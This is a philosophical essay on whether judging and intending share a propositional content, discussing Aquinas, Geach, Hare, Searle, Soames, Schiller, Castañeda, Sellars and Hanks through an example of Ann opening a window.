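Another question is how literally to take the talk of joining. Aquinas called a concept a "mental word", and he used the term for complete propositions as well as simple concepts. Like spoken words, mental words represent things and are a sort of utterance, but they remain within the mind. According to Hochschild, in *Mental Language in Aquinas?*, it would still be anachronistic to credit Aquinas with a theory of mental language like William of Ockham's in the fourteenth century or Jerry Fodor's in the twentieth.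 Those theories give thoughts themselves a structure of parts, as sentences have.

Hochschild thinks that, for Aquinas, only *what* we understand has this sort of structure. When Ben judges that Ann opened the window, we can analyse what he understands into what he would understand by "Ann" and by "opened the window", but his act of understanding it is a single act with no such parts. Hochschild borrows an example from Klima to show that a thing can represent something without resembling it. The pits on a compact disc encode a song but are nothing like the sounds.

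If Hochschild is right, Ben doesn't form his judgment by joining parts that were already in his mind. Russell's problem of how a list becomes a proposition would still arise for what Ben understands, but not for his act of understanding it. Ann's judgment and her intention might share what she understands in having them, but it would be misleading to picture them as containing the same composition, in the way two sentences can contain the same clause.

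### Gilson and Geach on existence

In his commentary on the *Sentences*, Aquinas distinguishes what a thing is from its being, and says that we grasp the first by simple understanding and the second by composing. The historian Étienne Gilson relied on this passage. As Vargas Della Casa reports, Gilson concluded that we have no genuine concept of existence and grasp it only by judging that something exists.

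Gilson supported this with an argument about grammar. "Peter runs" can be turned into "Peter is running", which joins two concepts. Changing "Peter is", in the sense that Peter exists, in the same way gives "Peter is being", where the last word adds nothing. Gilson inferred that "Peter is" contains only one concept, that of Peter, and that the verb *posits* his existence without predicating anything of him. If Gilson was right, nobody could entertain the thought that Peter exists while leaving open whether he does, so in this case at least there would be no neutral composition.

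Geach objects, as he did to Hume, that "exists" means the same whether or not anyone judges a sentence containing it to be true. Ann can say "If there is a key, I can unlock the window" without positing a key, and if she later learns that there is one, she can conclude that she can unlock the window.

Gilson later accepted that we have a "logical concept" of existence, which represents existence as though it were a kind of essence, and he distinguished this from grasping existence in a judgment. He could reply that Ann's if-clause contains only the logical concept. But then the premise she goes on to assert must contain the same concept, because otherwise her inference equivocates. Grasping existence in a judgment would therefore contribute nothing to the inference.

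Gilson is better read as explaining how people first come to know that things exist, not what "exists" means. Joseph Owens, who held much the same view, described existence as what is "originally known through a judgment". Geach's objection doesn't apply to this claim. But the claim doesn't show that composing is judging, since Ann might later be able to merely suppose what she first learned by judging.

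It is also doubtful that Aquinas held Gilson's view. Louis-Marie Régis objected in 1951 that in the commentary on *On Interpretation* Aquinas treats "is" as the predicate of "Socrates is", and says that a verb signifies a simple understanding. Vargas Della Casa defends Régis and offers another reading of the passage from the *Sentences*. On this reading, Aquinas was asking whether God, whose knowledge is simple, can know the complex things that propositions express. He contrasted God with humans, who have to compose to grasp *the being of a subject*, such as the being of Socrates. The being of a subject is already complex, so Aquinas could say this and still think we have a simple concept of being.

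### Stating and commanding

So far Aquinas has been discussing thoughts about how things already are, and Ann's intention isn't one of these. His seventh lesson on *On Interpretation* is more relevant, because there he lists five kinds of complete speech: statements, requests, commands, questions and calls for someone's attention. Only statements are true or false, because only they simply express what the intellect conceives. But reason also has the task of directing others according to what it conceives. We call to people to get their attention and question them to get an answer. To get them to act, we command those below us and make requests of those above us. These four kinds of speech express "a certain order following upon" what the speaker conceives.

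In *Summa Theologiae* I-II 17.1, Aquinas says that reason can either use the indicative to state what is to be done, as in "This is for you to do", or use the imperative to command it, as in "Do this". Ann could address either sentence to herself or to Ben.

This looks much like one composition under two moods. The phrase "following upon" suggests that a speaker conceives something before giving an order based on it. Aquinas's remark about implicit subjects also supports this reading. A listener knows whom the Latin imperative *aperi* ("open!") addresses, so one might say that the command implicitly composes opening with that person.

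There are also reasons to resist this reading. Aquinas says that composing gives us something true or false, and a command is neither, so a command may depend on a composition without containing one. He also says that a change in a verb's tense or mood concerns the action itself, while a change in its person or number concerns the subject. This would put the difference between "you open" and "open!" inside the verb, the word that introduces the composition. On the usual modern view, mood is instead added to a complete content. Neither grammatical remark is strong evidence, since Aquinas was classifying Latin words, not attitudes.

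Even if there is a single composition here, it differs from the one in Ann's forecast, because "This is for you to do" is about what she is to do, not what she will do. In the pollen case, Ann judges that she *will* open the window, but she also judges that she *is to* keep it shut, and she may tell herself to keep it shut. If her command shares a content with either judgment, it is with the second. To get from Aquinas's pair of sentences to a content common to forecasting and intending, a modern reader has to add the premise that "you are to keep it shut" and "you will keep it shut" contain the same composition, which Aquinas's contrast between the indicative and the imperative doesn't supply.

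Aquinas comes close to the idea of direction of fit. He holds that natural things are the measure of our thoughts about them, so a thought that disagrees with its object is false. An artisan's thought, however, is the measure of his work, which is "true" if it achieves what he conceived and "false" if it falls short. Similarly, when a shopper fails to buy what is on his list, the mistake is in what he does, not in the list. But the artisan may conceive just a bowl, not *that there be* a bowl, so his work can match or fail to match his conception without his having composed anything.

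### Whether the will composes anything

Intending to do something isn't the same as commanding oneself to do it, and intending seems to involve the will. Aquinas's account of assent suggests that the will does no composing of its own. He considers the objection that assent must belong to desire, because we consent to things through desire. He replies that assent belongs to the intellect, since to assent is to adhere to something outright, and that consent belongs to the will. He explains consenting as thinking along with another, so consent always relates to something that came before it, and the intellect comes before the will.

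The will can still affect what someone thinks. When Ben takes Ann's word, his will settles which of two sides he accepts, but his intellect must already have supplied both. Aristotle compared pursuit to affirmation, but the comparison doesn't require the will to join predicates to subjects. On the most natural reading of Aquinas, the will follows what the intellect presents to it.

Geach denied that there are inner acts of the will, or *volitions*, and he didn't think Aquinas believed in them either. He interpreted the will in Aquinas as a special kind of tendency. *Aquinas, Geach, and the Inner Acts of the Will* (Głowala 2023) discusses three main arguments Geach gave against volitions, which concern trying, voluntary omissions and natural theology. Omissions are an obvious difficulty for the view that whatever we do voluntarily must come from an inner act. Ann may voluntarily leave the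 window shut all afternoon without ever performing an act of willing it to stay shut. If her will is a tendency, this is easy to explain, because she can have a tendency without doing anything.

Głowala accepts the idea of tendencies but argues, against Geach, that it supports a defence of volitions, both as a reading of Aquinas and as a theory of action. He pays particular attention to when volitions occur. Tendencies and volitions are at least compatible. Ann might have a lasting tendency to keep the window shut that began when she resolved to obey her doctor, even if she performs no further act of will that afternoon.

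If Geach is right, Ann's intention can't contain an act of composing, because it isn't an act and has no acts as parts. But this wouldn't distinguish her intention from a lasting belief. Aquinas says that a sleeping person believes things because he has the habit of believing them, not because he is considering them. Both Ann's lasting belief and her lasting intention could depend on something she once composed. If Głowala is right, there can also be an act of settling on opening the window, as there is an act of judging that she will open it. Settling on it would still be an act of the will, directed at something her intellect had presented.

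Ann's intellect might present the proposition that she opens the window, or only the action of opening it. Aquinas's remarks on infinitives suggest something in between. He says that in "To walk is to be moving", the infinitive "to walk" works as a name. It signifies an action's belonging to a subject, but signifies that belonging as a thing in its own right. "To open the window" would then signify opening as something an agent does, without joining it to Ann or anyone else. If Ann intends this, she intends more than an action considered apart from any agent, but not yet anything true or false.

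## The view that one act of predication underlies both attitudes

If one neutral act of predication underlies both judging and intending, then what Aquinas called composing is not yet judging, and the intellect presents the will with a complete proposition. To judge or intend, Ann must either do something more than predicate or predicate in a particular way.

### From sentences to the will

Hare made this division for sentences in *The Language of Morals* (1952). Ben can tell Frank that Ann is going to open the window, or he can tell Ann to open it. In Hare's manner, one could rewrite what Ben says like this:

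- Ann's opening the window in the immediate future, yes.
- Ann's opening the window in the immediate future, please.

Hare called the part they share the *phrastic*, from a Greek verb for pointing something out. It describes what both sentences are about. He called "yes" and "please" *neustics*, from a Greek verb for nodding assent. The neustic shows whether the speaker is stating that something will happen or telling someone to make it happen.

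A phrastic is more than a list of words, since "Ann's phoning Ben" and "Ben's phoning Ann" describe different calls. But someone who says only "Ann's opening the window" hasn't stated or ordered anything. This makes the phrastic a good model of what a neutral joining in thought might be like.

Hare also connected sentences with attitudes. He thought that to assent sincerely to a statement is to believe it, and that anyone who sincerely assents to a command addressed to her carries it out, if the time has come and she is able to. Suppose Ben tells Ann to open the window at noon, and she sincerely assents at eleven. Her state for the next hour looks very much like an intention to open it at noon.

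However, "yes" and "please" each mark the mood of a sentence and also signal that the speaker subscribes to what is said. An actor who shouts "Open the window!" on stage uses the imperative mood but doesn't order anyone to do anything. Hare later used separate signs for mood and subscription. Thoughts seem to need the same separation. Ann can wonder whether *to* open the window, which is different from wondering whether she *will*, although she hasn't made up her mind in either case.

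Geach modelled judging on saying something in one's heart, but he also remarked that human thought is "both theoretical and practical" (quoted in Williams 1978). In "Judging and Willing", a chapter of *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963), Kenny modified Geach's theory of judgment and extended it to acts of will. A simple version of such an extension can use Geach's notation. When Ann judges that she is opening the window, her Idea of herself stands to her Idea of the window in the relation §(opening). When she wills to open it, the same Ideas stand in the same relation, but what she says in her heart is a command. If Hare was right that a statement and a command can share a phrastic, then judging and willing can share a content.

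The extension inherits the weakness of Geach's theory, which is that "§" is undefined. It also requires acts of will, which Geach rejected.

### Searle and the accidental opening

In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle applied a similar scheme to mental states in general. He wrote a state as S(r), where S is its *psychological mode*, such as belief, desire or intention, and r is its representative content. The content determines the state's *conditions of satisfaction*, which are what must be the case for a belief to be true or a desire to be fulfilled.

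Searle gave intentions an extra condition, that an intention must cause what satisfies it. As Kissine explains, a desire can be satisfied however its object comes about. If Ann wants a glass of water, her desire is satisfied when she gets one, whoever brings it. But if she intends to raise her arm, her intention isn't satisfied when somebody else hoists the arm with a rope and pulley.

Suppose Ann gets up to open the window, trips on the rug, and knocks the window open with her elbow. She has opened the window, so Ben was right if he predicted that she would. But she hasn't carried out her intention, even though it caused her to get up. Searle would say that the full content of her intention was that she open the window *by way of carrying out this very intention*.

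This is awkward for anyone who thinks that Ann intends exactly what Ben predicts. One could reply that people can also judge the longer content. Ann might judge that she will open the window by way of carrying out this intention, and Ben might judge much the same about her. But when Ben simply predicts that she will open it, he isn't thinking about her intentions, so his prediction and her intention share only part of their content.

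A better reply puts the extra condition in the mode, whereas Searle thought it was part of the content. One carries out an intention only if one does the thing *through* being settled on it, in the right sort of way. This doesn't require Ann to think about her own intention. A toddler who reaches for a cup intends to get it, and it is hard to believe that he is thinking about his intention. On this reply, Ann's intention and Ben's prediction can have the same content, that Ann opens the window.

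### The argument in steps

The following argument for mental predication is a reconstruction, which draws on Hare, Kenny and Searle but quotes none of them.

1. If Ann merely has concepts of herself, of opening and of the window, or runs through them one after another, she has not yet intended anything, any more than she has judged anything.
2. So when she intends to open the window, something must join these concepts into a thought that can be fulfilled or unfulfilled, just as something joins them in a judgment into a thought that can be true or false.
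3. What Ann intends can be the very thing that Ben predicts.
4. It could not be the same thing if the concepts were joined differently in her intention and in his prediction.
5. The joining in her intention doesn't commit her to thinking that she will open the window, and the joining in his prediction doesn't commit him to getting it opened.
6. So the best explanation is that her intention and his prediction contain the same neutral joining, and that something else makes one an intention and the other a prediction.

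The first two steps are the most secure. If Ann intends to put the plant on the book but puts the book on the plant, she has failed to do what she intended, although she had all the right concepts in mind. Her intention must therefore involve more than the concepts.

Crawford (2014) makes a similar point about belief in *Propositional or Non-Propositional Attitudes?*. He discusses Michael Jubien, who proposed doing without propositions by treating belief as a relation between a person and several separate items. But believing that all dogs bark and believing that everything that barks is a dog would relate a person to the same items, so Jubien added that believers themselves hook the items together in a particular way. Crawford thinks this hooking together is best understood as a mental act of predication.

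Crawford also supports the third step. Jubien suggested that a believer has a single "belief-property", such as *believing all dogs to bark*. This works when two people believe the same thing, since both have the same property. But suppose Tom believes that all dogs bark, Maggie doubts it and Philip fears it. They have three different properties, and nothing in the theory represents what their attitudes have in common. The theory also can't express "Maggie believes everything Tom says". Crawford argues that we have to separate the attitude from its content to make sense of such sentences.

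The same might be said of intention, since "Ben predicted everything that Ann intended" is an acceptable sentence and seems to imply that there were things she intended and he predicted. But people also predict eclipses, which are events, not propositions, so perhaps what Ben predicted and Ann intended was an action, her opening of the window. The sentence shows that the two attitudes have something in common, but the third step of the argument also requires this common element to be a whole made by joining opening to Ann. Anyone who takes the infinitive in "intends to open the window" at face value will deny that it is.

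The fifth step relies on cases like the swollen frame, which show that the joining in an intention can't commit Ann in the way judging does, but don't show that it is the same joining as in a judgment. Hanks thinks people can combine the same object and property in different ways, each with its own force, and still produce thoughts that match the same outcomes. If so, the fourth step is false, at least if "the same thing" in the third means only that Ann's intention and Ben's prediction match the same outcomes. The main advantage of a single neutral joining is simplicity. People also hope, doubt and suppose that Ann will open the window, and ask whether she will, and a single way of joining would explain all of these without a separate way for each.

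### Soames's neutral predication

Soames developed the best-known modern version of this view. The traditional theory was that propositions represent things as being a certain way, and people represent things by standing in some relation to propositions. Soames reverses the explanation. On his account, people represent things by predicating properties of them, and a proposition is a *type* of act they perform in doing so. Schiller, in *Acts of Desire*, illustrates the theory with his parrot, Rodrigo. The proposition that Rodrigo is red is the act type of predicating redness of Rodrigo. Anyone who can pick out Rodrigo and redness can perform an act of this type by seeing him as red, imagining him as red, or saying that he is.

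Soames calls the basic act *entertaining*, and it is neutral. He compares it to travelling, which people may do by walking, running or crawling. Someone predicates redness of Rodrigo whether they judge that he is red, ask whether he is, tell him to be red, or want him to be red. If intending works the same way, Ann predicates of herself the property of opening the window both when she judges that she will open it and when she intends to.

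The neutrality of predication also explains how people can have complex thoughts. Reiland points out in *Predication and the Frege-Geach Problem* that someone who judges that Ann did *not* open the window doesn't have to judge that she did. On Soames's theory, he only has to entertain the thought that she did and then judge it untrue. A philosopher who thinks that every act of predication commits the thinker to the truth of what is predicated has to explain why this person isn't contradicting himself.

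The comparison with travelling can be taken in two ways, which give different accounts of Ann's intention. Soames sometimes treats judging as predicating plus an evaluation of what one has predicated. Her intention would then include a part that she could also have without intending or judging anything. But he is also inclined to say that judging is a special way of predicating, as walking is a way of travelling. A walker doesn't first travel and then add walking to it. On this second reading, judging and intending share an act only in the sense that walking and running do. That is enough for a common content, since a walker and a runner can cover the same route. But it is much closer to the idea that Ann joins opening to herself in two different ways. Schiller notes that the remaining dispute is about whether anyone ever *merely* entertains a thought.

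It is also unclear what the basic act is. Schiller quotes Stephen Schiffer's complaint that Soames doesn't define what it is to predicate a property of a thing. Calling predication an act doesn't by itself explain how it unifies a thought, because acts can make up a list too. Reiland's example is making dough. Someone who thinks of pouring water, then of adding flour, then of mixing has thought of three acts, but she hasn't grasped how to make dough unless she understands that the mixing combines the water and the flour. Similarly, it isn't enough to think of Ann, of opening the window, and of predicating. One has to predicate the one of the other, and Soames takes this as basic. (Reiland also agrees with Hanks that nothing neutral could represent things as being a certain way.)

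Soames could answer that every theory has to take something as basic, and that something people do is a better choice than an abstract object with a mysterious power to represent. That seems fair. But the theory then only names what joins Ann's concepts, and the case that the same thing joins them in her intention still depends on the argument above.

### Whether direction of fit can explain the difference

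If the same predication occurs in Ann's judgment and in her intention, any difference between them must come from the mode, or from how she performs the predication. Philosophers usually explain this difference by direction of fit. Several have doubted that this explanation works, including some who want to keep the notion.

Kissine raises a difficulty for Searle that is especially relevant to Ann, because her attitudes are about the future. Suppose she believes that the window will be open at noon and also wants it to be open then, but at noon it is shut. The world then matches neither attitude. Searle locates the fault in the belief in one case and in the world in the other, because Ann can correct the mismatch by changing her belief but not by changing her desire. Kissine accepts that rational people respond to mismatches this way, but he thinks this explains the difference between belief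 and desire only metaphorically.

Blaming the world is odd in any case. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, imagines someone who has outgrown last year's jeans and complains that they ought to fit. The complaint is petulant because the jeans can't do anything about it, and Ann would be equally petulant if she told the window frame that it ought to move.

One could try to replace the metaphor with an account of how beliefs and desires behave. Michael Smith proposed that a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person perceives that it isn't, whereas a desire for it tends to persist and to dispose the person to bring it about. Frost replies with counterexamples. Someone who has trusted a friend for years may go on believing he is innocent despite appearances, and look for reasons to doubt them. A desire can also disappear when the person sees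 the facts. If I want the car to be red *now* and see that it isn't, I may stop wanting that because I realize I can't have it.

Lloyd Humberstone, in *Direction of Fit* (1992), tried to explain the difference by what people intend with regard to their own attitudes. He used a conditional notation, in which "Intend (x / y)" means that someone intends that x, given that y. As Frost sets it out, belief involves the background intention

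Intend (¬Bp / ¬p),

which is the intention not to believe something if it isn't so. Desire involves

Intend (p / Wp),

which is the intention that something be so if one wants it. This has a real attraction. A false belief is a mistake by the believer's own lights, because she has failed at something she was trying to do.

But people don't always intend to get what they want. In the pollen case, Ann longs to open the window but intends to keep it shut, so she has the desire without the background intention. Humberstone saw this problem and conceded that "intend" was too strong a word for the attitude he had in mind. Frost objects that Humberstone didn't say what the right word was.

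An even more serious problem is that Humberstone uses an intention to explain direction of fit, which is itself supposed to explain what makes something an intention. He knew his account was circular and defended it against one version of this complaint. But the circularity is hard to accept for anyone who believes in mental predication. Ann's intention to open the window would consist of a neutral predication and a further intention, that she open the window if she intends to. That further intention would presumably consist of another neutral predication and another intention, and so on, without our ever learning what turns a predication into an intention.

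Gregory (2012), in *Changing Direction on Direction of Fit*, raises a different problem for Humberstone, similar to a standard objection to Smith, and proposes understanding direction of fit in normative terms instead. Frost argues that normative accounts in general can't work either. To count as two directions of fit, they should be a single relation with its terms reversed, so that beliefs ought to fit the world and the world ought to fit desires or intentions. Frost finds three places where this symmetry fails.

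- There is a sense in which every belief ought to be true, however pleasant or useful it would be to believe something false. It is hard to find the same sense of "ought" in which the world should match every desire. Someone may want to commit murder out of curiosity, and nothing about the world is amiss if he doesn't. Frost goes through moral, biological and other norms and concludes that the most promising candidate is a bare standard of correctness, like the standard by which a pianist plays the right notes.
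- Every belief is subject to this standard, but an intention may give it nothing to apply to. Anscombe described a man who means to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. On Frost's reading, he never even begins to buy any, so there is no purchase that could be correct or incorrect.
- People can believe almost anything, including that 2 + 2 = 4. If an intention must concern what the person herself will do, then beliefs and intentions differ in their possible contents as well as in direction. If we drop this restriction, and allow that someone could intend that 2 + 2 = 4, we lose the connection with action that direction of fit was meant to explain.

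These are good reasons to doubt that judging and intending are mirror images, but weaker reasons to doubt that they share a content. The fact that Ben can predict an eclipse but can't promise one doesn't show that he and Ann have different things in mind when she promises to open the window and he predicts that she will. Similarly, judgments can have a wider range of contents than intentions without differing from them where the ranges overlap.

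A believer in mental predication doesn't need the symmetry either. He does need some account of how the modes differ, but he could base it on what the attitudes do. Ann's intention leads her to look for ways to open the window, makes her less inclined to reconsider, and gets her out of her chair at noon. Her judgment that she will open it does none of this by itself, and she gives it up when the evidence turns against it. This account avoids the metaphor, and it also avoids the circularity as long as it doesn't use intention to explain intention. But it gives no independent support to the idea of a common element, because someone who thinks that intentions are directed at actions, or that Ann joins the concepts differently when she intends, can accept it too.

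### Desires that nobody predicates

Schiller argues that people can want something without predicating anything of anything. He directs this objection at every theory that says people come to have thoughts with contents by combining objects and properties. He focuses on *occurrent* desires, those active in someone's mind at a particular time, and mentions intentions only in passing.

In Schiller's first case, a man lying in bed can't sleep and eventually realises that this is because he is cold. He notices that the window is open, gets up and closes it. He evidently wanted the window to be closed, but he thought that it was open, that he was cold, and that the open window was making him cold. Schiller sees no reason to suppose that he also thought of the window as closed, or of himself as warm. The discomfort and these judgments are enough to give him the desire. The properties the man predicates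 therefore don't match the content of what he wants.

Soames allows unconscious predication, so one could reply that the man thought of the window as closed without being aware of it. Schiller answers that without this thought the man would still feel cold, blame the window, and act. Schiller adds that combining an object with a property can't motivate anyone the way a desire does.

This last point doesn't count against Soames, who never claimed that merely entertaining a thought motivates people. On his view, wanting the window to be closed is a *special* way of entertaining the thought that it is closed, just as running is a fast way of travelling.

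The subtraction also seems to leave too little to explain why the man closes the window rather than opening it wider. Besides feeling cold and believing that the open window is the cause, it seems he must think that he would be warmer if the window were closed. In thinking this, he predicates being closed of the window without judging that it is closed, which is what Soames means by neutral predication. Schiller could reply that the man has enough experience with windows to go straight from the cause of his discomfort to the remedy without this thought. That may sometimes happen, but the more automatic his response is, the less obvious it is that he had an active desire with the specific content that the window be closed, rather than just an urge to stop being cold.

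Schiller's other case is about desires with no single best description. He is waiting for a bus, on his way to lunch with a friend who will be serving vegan crab cakes, and he thinks about their crisp texture and the tartar sauce. He clearly wants something. It could be that he has vegan crab cakes for lunch, that his friend serves them, that he tastes one, or even that he tastes an ordinary crab cake, since hers taste exactly the same. These are different propositions, and some could be true without the others. It is implausible that he is performing a separate act of predication for each, and equally implausible that he has picked out just one.

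Schiller doubts that we can save a single content for the desire by saying that several reports of it are merely acceptable in conversation, at least when people report their own desires. He thinks the desire gets its contents indirectly, from a craving together with various beliefs about what would satisfy it. At the end of the paper he admits that, intuitively, the person at the bus stop doesn't seem to have a propositional attitude at all. If that is right, the example is a problem for shared propositional content, and not only for the idea that an act of predication supplies it.

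### From wanting to intending

Intending is more than wanting something and believing that a certain action will bring it about. Ann can want to open the window, and know how, without being settled on opening it. Schiller mentions in a note the view that intending is just this combination of desire and belief. If that view were right, the cases above would carry over to intentions.

Schiller's objection is weak when someone decides to open a window by deliberating. She can hardly have asked herself whether to open it without connecting that act in thought with herself, or at least with someone who would do it. That connection remains when she answers the question.

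The objection is stronger for things people do intentionally without deciding to. The man in the cold room may simply have got up and closed the window. If he could want it closed without thinking of it as closed, he may also have been able to intend to close it without that thought. But something must still guide him as he pushes the window until it is shut and then stops. If he intends to close it, he must be able to tell whether he has finished, which requires at least the ability to think of the window as closed. He can have this ability without exercising it, so this doesn't show that every intention contains an act of predication. It suggests a weaker claim, that people can intend only what they are able to predicate.

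The weaker claim may be all that lasting intentions require. Schiller grants that Soames can treat lasting attitudes as dispositions to have occurrent ones. If Ann decides at nine to open the window at noon, she has the intention all morning, even while she is working on her accounts and presumably not predicating anything about the window.

The crab cake example applies less well to intention. The desire at the bus stop is indeterminate partly because someone can want something without choosing between the things that would satisfy him. Settling on something often requires that choice, so once Schiller's diner has to order from a menu, he has to decide whether the ordinary crab cake will do. Some of the candidate contents are also ruled out, because he can want his friend to serve vegan crab cakes, but whether she does is not ordinarily up to him. Where several contents remain, they are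 often related as means and ends. Ann may intend to open the window, to let in some air and to make the room less stuffy, and it is not strange to credit her with all three intentions, since she would give one as her reason for another.

Some indeterminacy remains. Ann may get up to open the window without having settled whether opening it only a crack would count as doing what she intended. But her prediction that she will open the window can be vague in the same way, and nobody concludes from this that she isn't predicting anything.

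Even if Schiller is right about unreflective intentions as well as desires, it doesn't follow that Ann's intention and her judgment have different contents. In his main argument, he accepts that desires have propositions as their contents and denies only that people must perform an act of predication to have such desires. He thinks people can become related to a proposition in many ways, and that feelings can play a part in some of them. One could then accept that Ann intends exactly what Ben predicts but deny that she has to perform the same mental act as he does. The reconstructed argument conflates these two claims when it moves from a common content to a common act of joining. To justify that step, it needs the further premise that a thought can have a structured content only if the thinker has put the parts together herself.

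## The view that judging and intending join subject and predicate differently

The case for a single neutral predication rested on the assumption that if Ann and Ben joined the same concepts in different ways, Ann couldn't intend the very thing Ben predicts. Several philosophers think people do join concepts differently when they judge and when they intend. They agree that Ann's judgment and her intention both concern Ann, opening and the window, but deny that the two attitudes share anything true or false. In the mildest version of this view, Hector-Neri Castañeda thought that the contents differ but kept contents separate from attitudes. Peter Hanks holds that joining the parts is already an act of judging, asking or ordering. The most radical critics deny that a complete thought can ever lack force entirely, even in an if-clause.

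### Castañeda's practitions

In *Thinking and Doing* (1975), Castañeda held that Ann takes a single attitude to different contents when she judges and when she intends, which is nearly the opposite of saying that she takes different attitudes to a shared content. Bratman (1999), in *Castañeda's Theory of Thought and Action*, describes the single attitude as endorsement. Someone who believes that it will rain endorses the proposition that it will rain. Someone who intends to run endorses what Castañeda expressed as "I to run", not the proposition that she will run.

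He called such contents *practitions*. Rapaport, in *Prolegomena to a Study of Hector-Neri Castañeda’s Influence on Artificial Intelligence*, gives their general form as "agent A to do action X". Intentions are first-person practitions, of the form "I to do X". When Ann intends to open the window, she endorses the practition "I to open the window". When she judges that she will open it, she endorses the proposition "I will open the window". The subject and action are the same in both contents, but the connection between them differs. Good, in *The Question of Conation in Action Theory*, writes the practition for jumping as "I (to) jump", where "(to)" stands for a *practical copula* that connects subject and predicate in an "actional, as opposed to a contemplative, way".

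The "I" is essential. Castañeda was also the first to study *quasi-indicators*, such as "she herself", which people use to report someone else's first-person thoughts. In the rota case, Ann doesn't judge that she herself will open the window. Rapaport describes a related example from the AI researcher Martha Pollack, in which a woman plans to borrow lunch money from Steve when he passes her office. Her plan depends on Steve passing by, but Pollack, citing Castañeda, argues that the woman can't intend that he pass by, because intentions are first-person attitudes.

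Ann can have a practition in mind without intending anything. On Castañeda's account, as Good sets it out, when Ann focuses on herself and on opening the window, she forms the thought "I to open the window". She intends to open it only if she endorses this thought, and endorsing it triggers the action unless something interferes. Before she endorses it, she may be wondering whether *to* open the window, whereas if she wonders whether she *will*, she is considering a proposition.

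Castañeda can also accept the modus ponens argument as it stands. Ben's proposition is the same whether or not he endorses it, and he can leave a practition unendorsed too. But Castañeda denies the further premise that what Ann intends is the same as what she judges. On his view, her judgment and her intention share a subject, an action and an attitude, but their complete contents differ.

Good argues that the content of an intention can't be a proposition, because someone can endorse "I will jump" without jumping, but can't endorse "I (to) jump" without jumping unless something goes wrong. This difference seems real, and the pollen case is an example of it. But it only shows that intending isn't *judging* a proposition to be true. Someone who thinks judging and intending share a content agrees with that, and says that intending is a different attitude to the same proposition. Good's argument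 rules this out only if there is only one attitude a person can take to a proposition.

It is doubtful that endorsing a proposition and endorsing a practition are the same attitude. Myles Brand objected to Castañeda that a man might focus on himself jumping to touch the ceiling and still not jump. Good's reply is that Brand has left out the endorsement, which is what moves the man to act. But when Ann endorses a proposition, she relies on it in her reasoning and gives it up if the evidence goes against it, whereas when she endorses a practition, she gets out of her chair. If endorsing plays such different roles in the two cases, calling it one attitude doesn't make the theory much simpler.

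### Sellars's "shall"

Wilfrid Sellars put the practical element outside the content. On his account, Ann's intention has the form "Shall [I open the window]", and the bracketed part is an ordinary proposition, which Ben could predict. *Conditional Promises and Conditional Intentions* (Sellars 2023) states the basic principle that the logic of intentions is parasitic on the logic of their contents. If one proposition follows from another, the corresponding intentions are related in the same way.

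Castañeda objected that this gives the wrong results for conditional intentions. Suppose Ann intends to open the window if she finishes her accounts by noon. In Sellars's notation, her intention is

Shall [I finish my accounts by noon → I open the window].

A conditional of this kind is equivalent to its contrapositive, so her intention should also be equivalent to

Shall [I do not open the window → I do not finish my accounts by noon].

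But this sounds like a plan to leave her accounts unfinished if the window sticks. On Castañeda's view, "I finish my accounts" is a proposition, which states a condition, whereas "I to open the window" is a practition. The contrapositive exchanges their copulas, since not opening the window is now the condition and not finishing the accounts is now the thing to do. It therefore has a different content from the original.

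Both intentions fail in exactly the same circumstances, when Ann finishes her accounts and leaves the window shut. One could say this in Sellars's defence, but it suggests that two intentions can differ even though the same outcomes satisfy them. A better defence would move "shall" inside the conditional, to give "If I finish my accounts by noon, shall [I open the window]". This also blocks the unwanted equivalence, without practitions. Sellars couldn't use it, because he didn't allow "shall" to occur inside a larger logical compound. So the objection counts against his restriction on "shall" more than against the idea that judging and intending share a proposition.

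A similar problem arises with "or". "I open the window" entails "I open the window or smash it", but Ann can intend to open the window without intending to open or smash it. Rapaport quotes the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who report the claim that a separate logic for practitions avoids such results. Separation can't be enough by itself, because the separate logic could still allow "I to open the window" to entail "I to open the window or to smash it". Cohen and Levesque also report Bratman's worry that the necessary connections between propositions and practitions may not be derivable. If Ann intends to open the window and believes that she will open it only if she moves the plant, Sellars can say that the same proposition occurs in her intention and her belief, but Castañeda needs a further principle to connect "I to open the window" with "I open the window".

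The two accounts also differ about whose actions a person can intend. Sellars thought that Ann could intend that Ben open the window, although this intention would lead her to act only through reasoning about how to influence him. Castañeda thought that she could intend only actions of her own, such as getting Ben to open it.

### Joining as judging, asking or ordering

On both the "shall" account and the practition account, a person can have a content in mind without committing themselves. Hanks denies this for the simplest thoughts. He developed his view in a 2011 paper and in *Propositional Content* (2015), partly in opposition to Soames, who holds that predication is neutral.

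Reiland sets out Hanks's argument, which compares predicating with sorting marbles. If Ben is sorting marbles by colour and puts a green one in the red pile, he has made a mistake. It is a mistake only because putting a marble in that pile commits him to its being red. Similarly, Hanks argues, someone who predicates opening the window of Ann does something incorrect if Ann doesn't open it, and this is possible only if predicating commits that person to her opening it.

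Reiland finds this convincing, but the comparison may not cover everything that can be false. Suppose Ben assumes for the sake of argument that Ann has opened the window, and she hasn't. What he assumes is false, but he hasn't made a mistake. Hanks could reply that calling an assumption false just means that anyone who judged it would be mistaken. But this would show only that we understand falsity through judging, not that every act of predicating is a judgment.

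*Predication and Two Concepts of Judgment* (Reiland 2019) distinguishes taking a stand on how things are from settling a question in the light of one's evidence. Here, "judging" means only taking a stand, which Ben does even if he is only guessing that Ann will open the window. Settling a question is more demanding, and it is the closer counterpart of deciding, because it ends deliberation about what to believe as a decision ends deliberation about what to do. But intending doesn't include even the less demanding kind of judging. In the swollen-frame case, Ann intends to open the window without even guessing that she will.

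Hanks therefore needs ways of combining Ann with opening the window that don't amount to judging, and he thinks there are two. People also combine an object and a property when they ask a question or give an order. Reiland writes "⊢" for the committed sort of predication, and we can add "?" and "!" for the others. Ben can then do three things with the same materials:

- ⊢ ⟨Ann, opening the window⟩: he judges that Ann opens the window, which is true or false.
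- ? ⟨Ann, opening the window⟩: he asks whether Ann opens the window, and his question has an answer.
- ! ⟨Ann, opening the window⟩: he orders Ann to open the window, and she fulfils the order or doesn't.

The angle brackets contain only a list. Frege put his judgment stroke in front of a content that was already complete, but on Hanks's view the sign in front joins the items on the list. Without that sign, nothing is left that could be true, answered or fulfilled.

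According to Schmitz and Mras, Hanks supports this division by appealing to direction of fit. A judgment is supposed to fit the world, while an order is supposed to get the world to fit it. Hanks suggests that a question has a third direction, from one representation to another, because an answer is itself a representation. There couldn't be a fourth direction, from world to world, because it would involve no representation.

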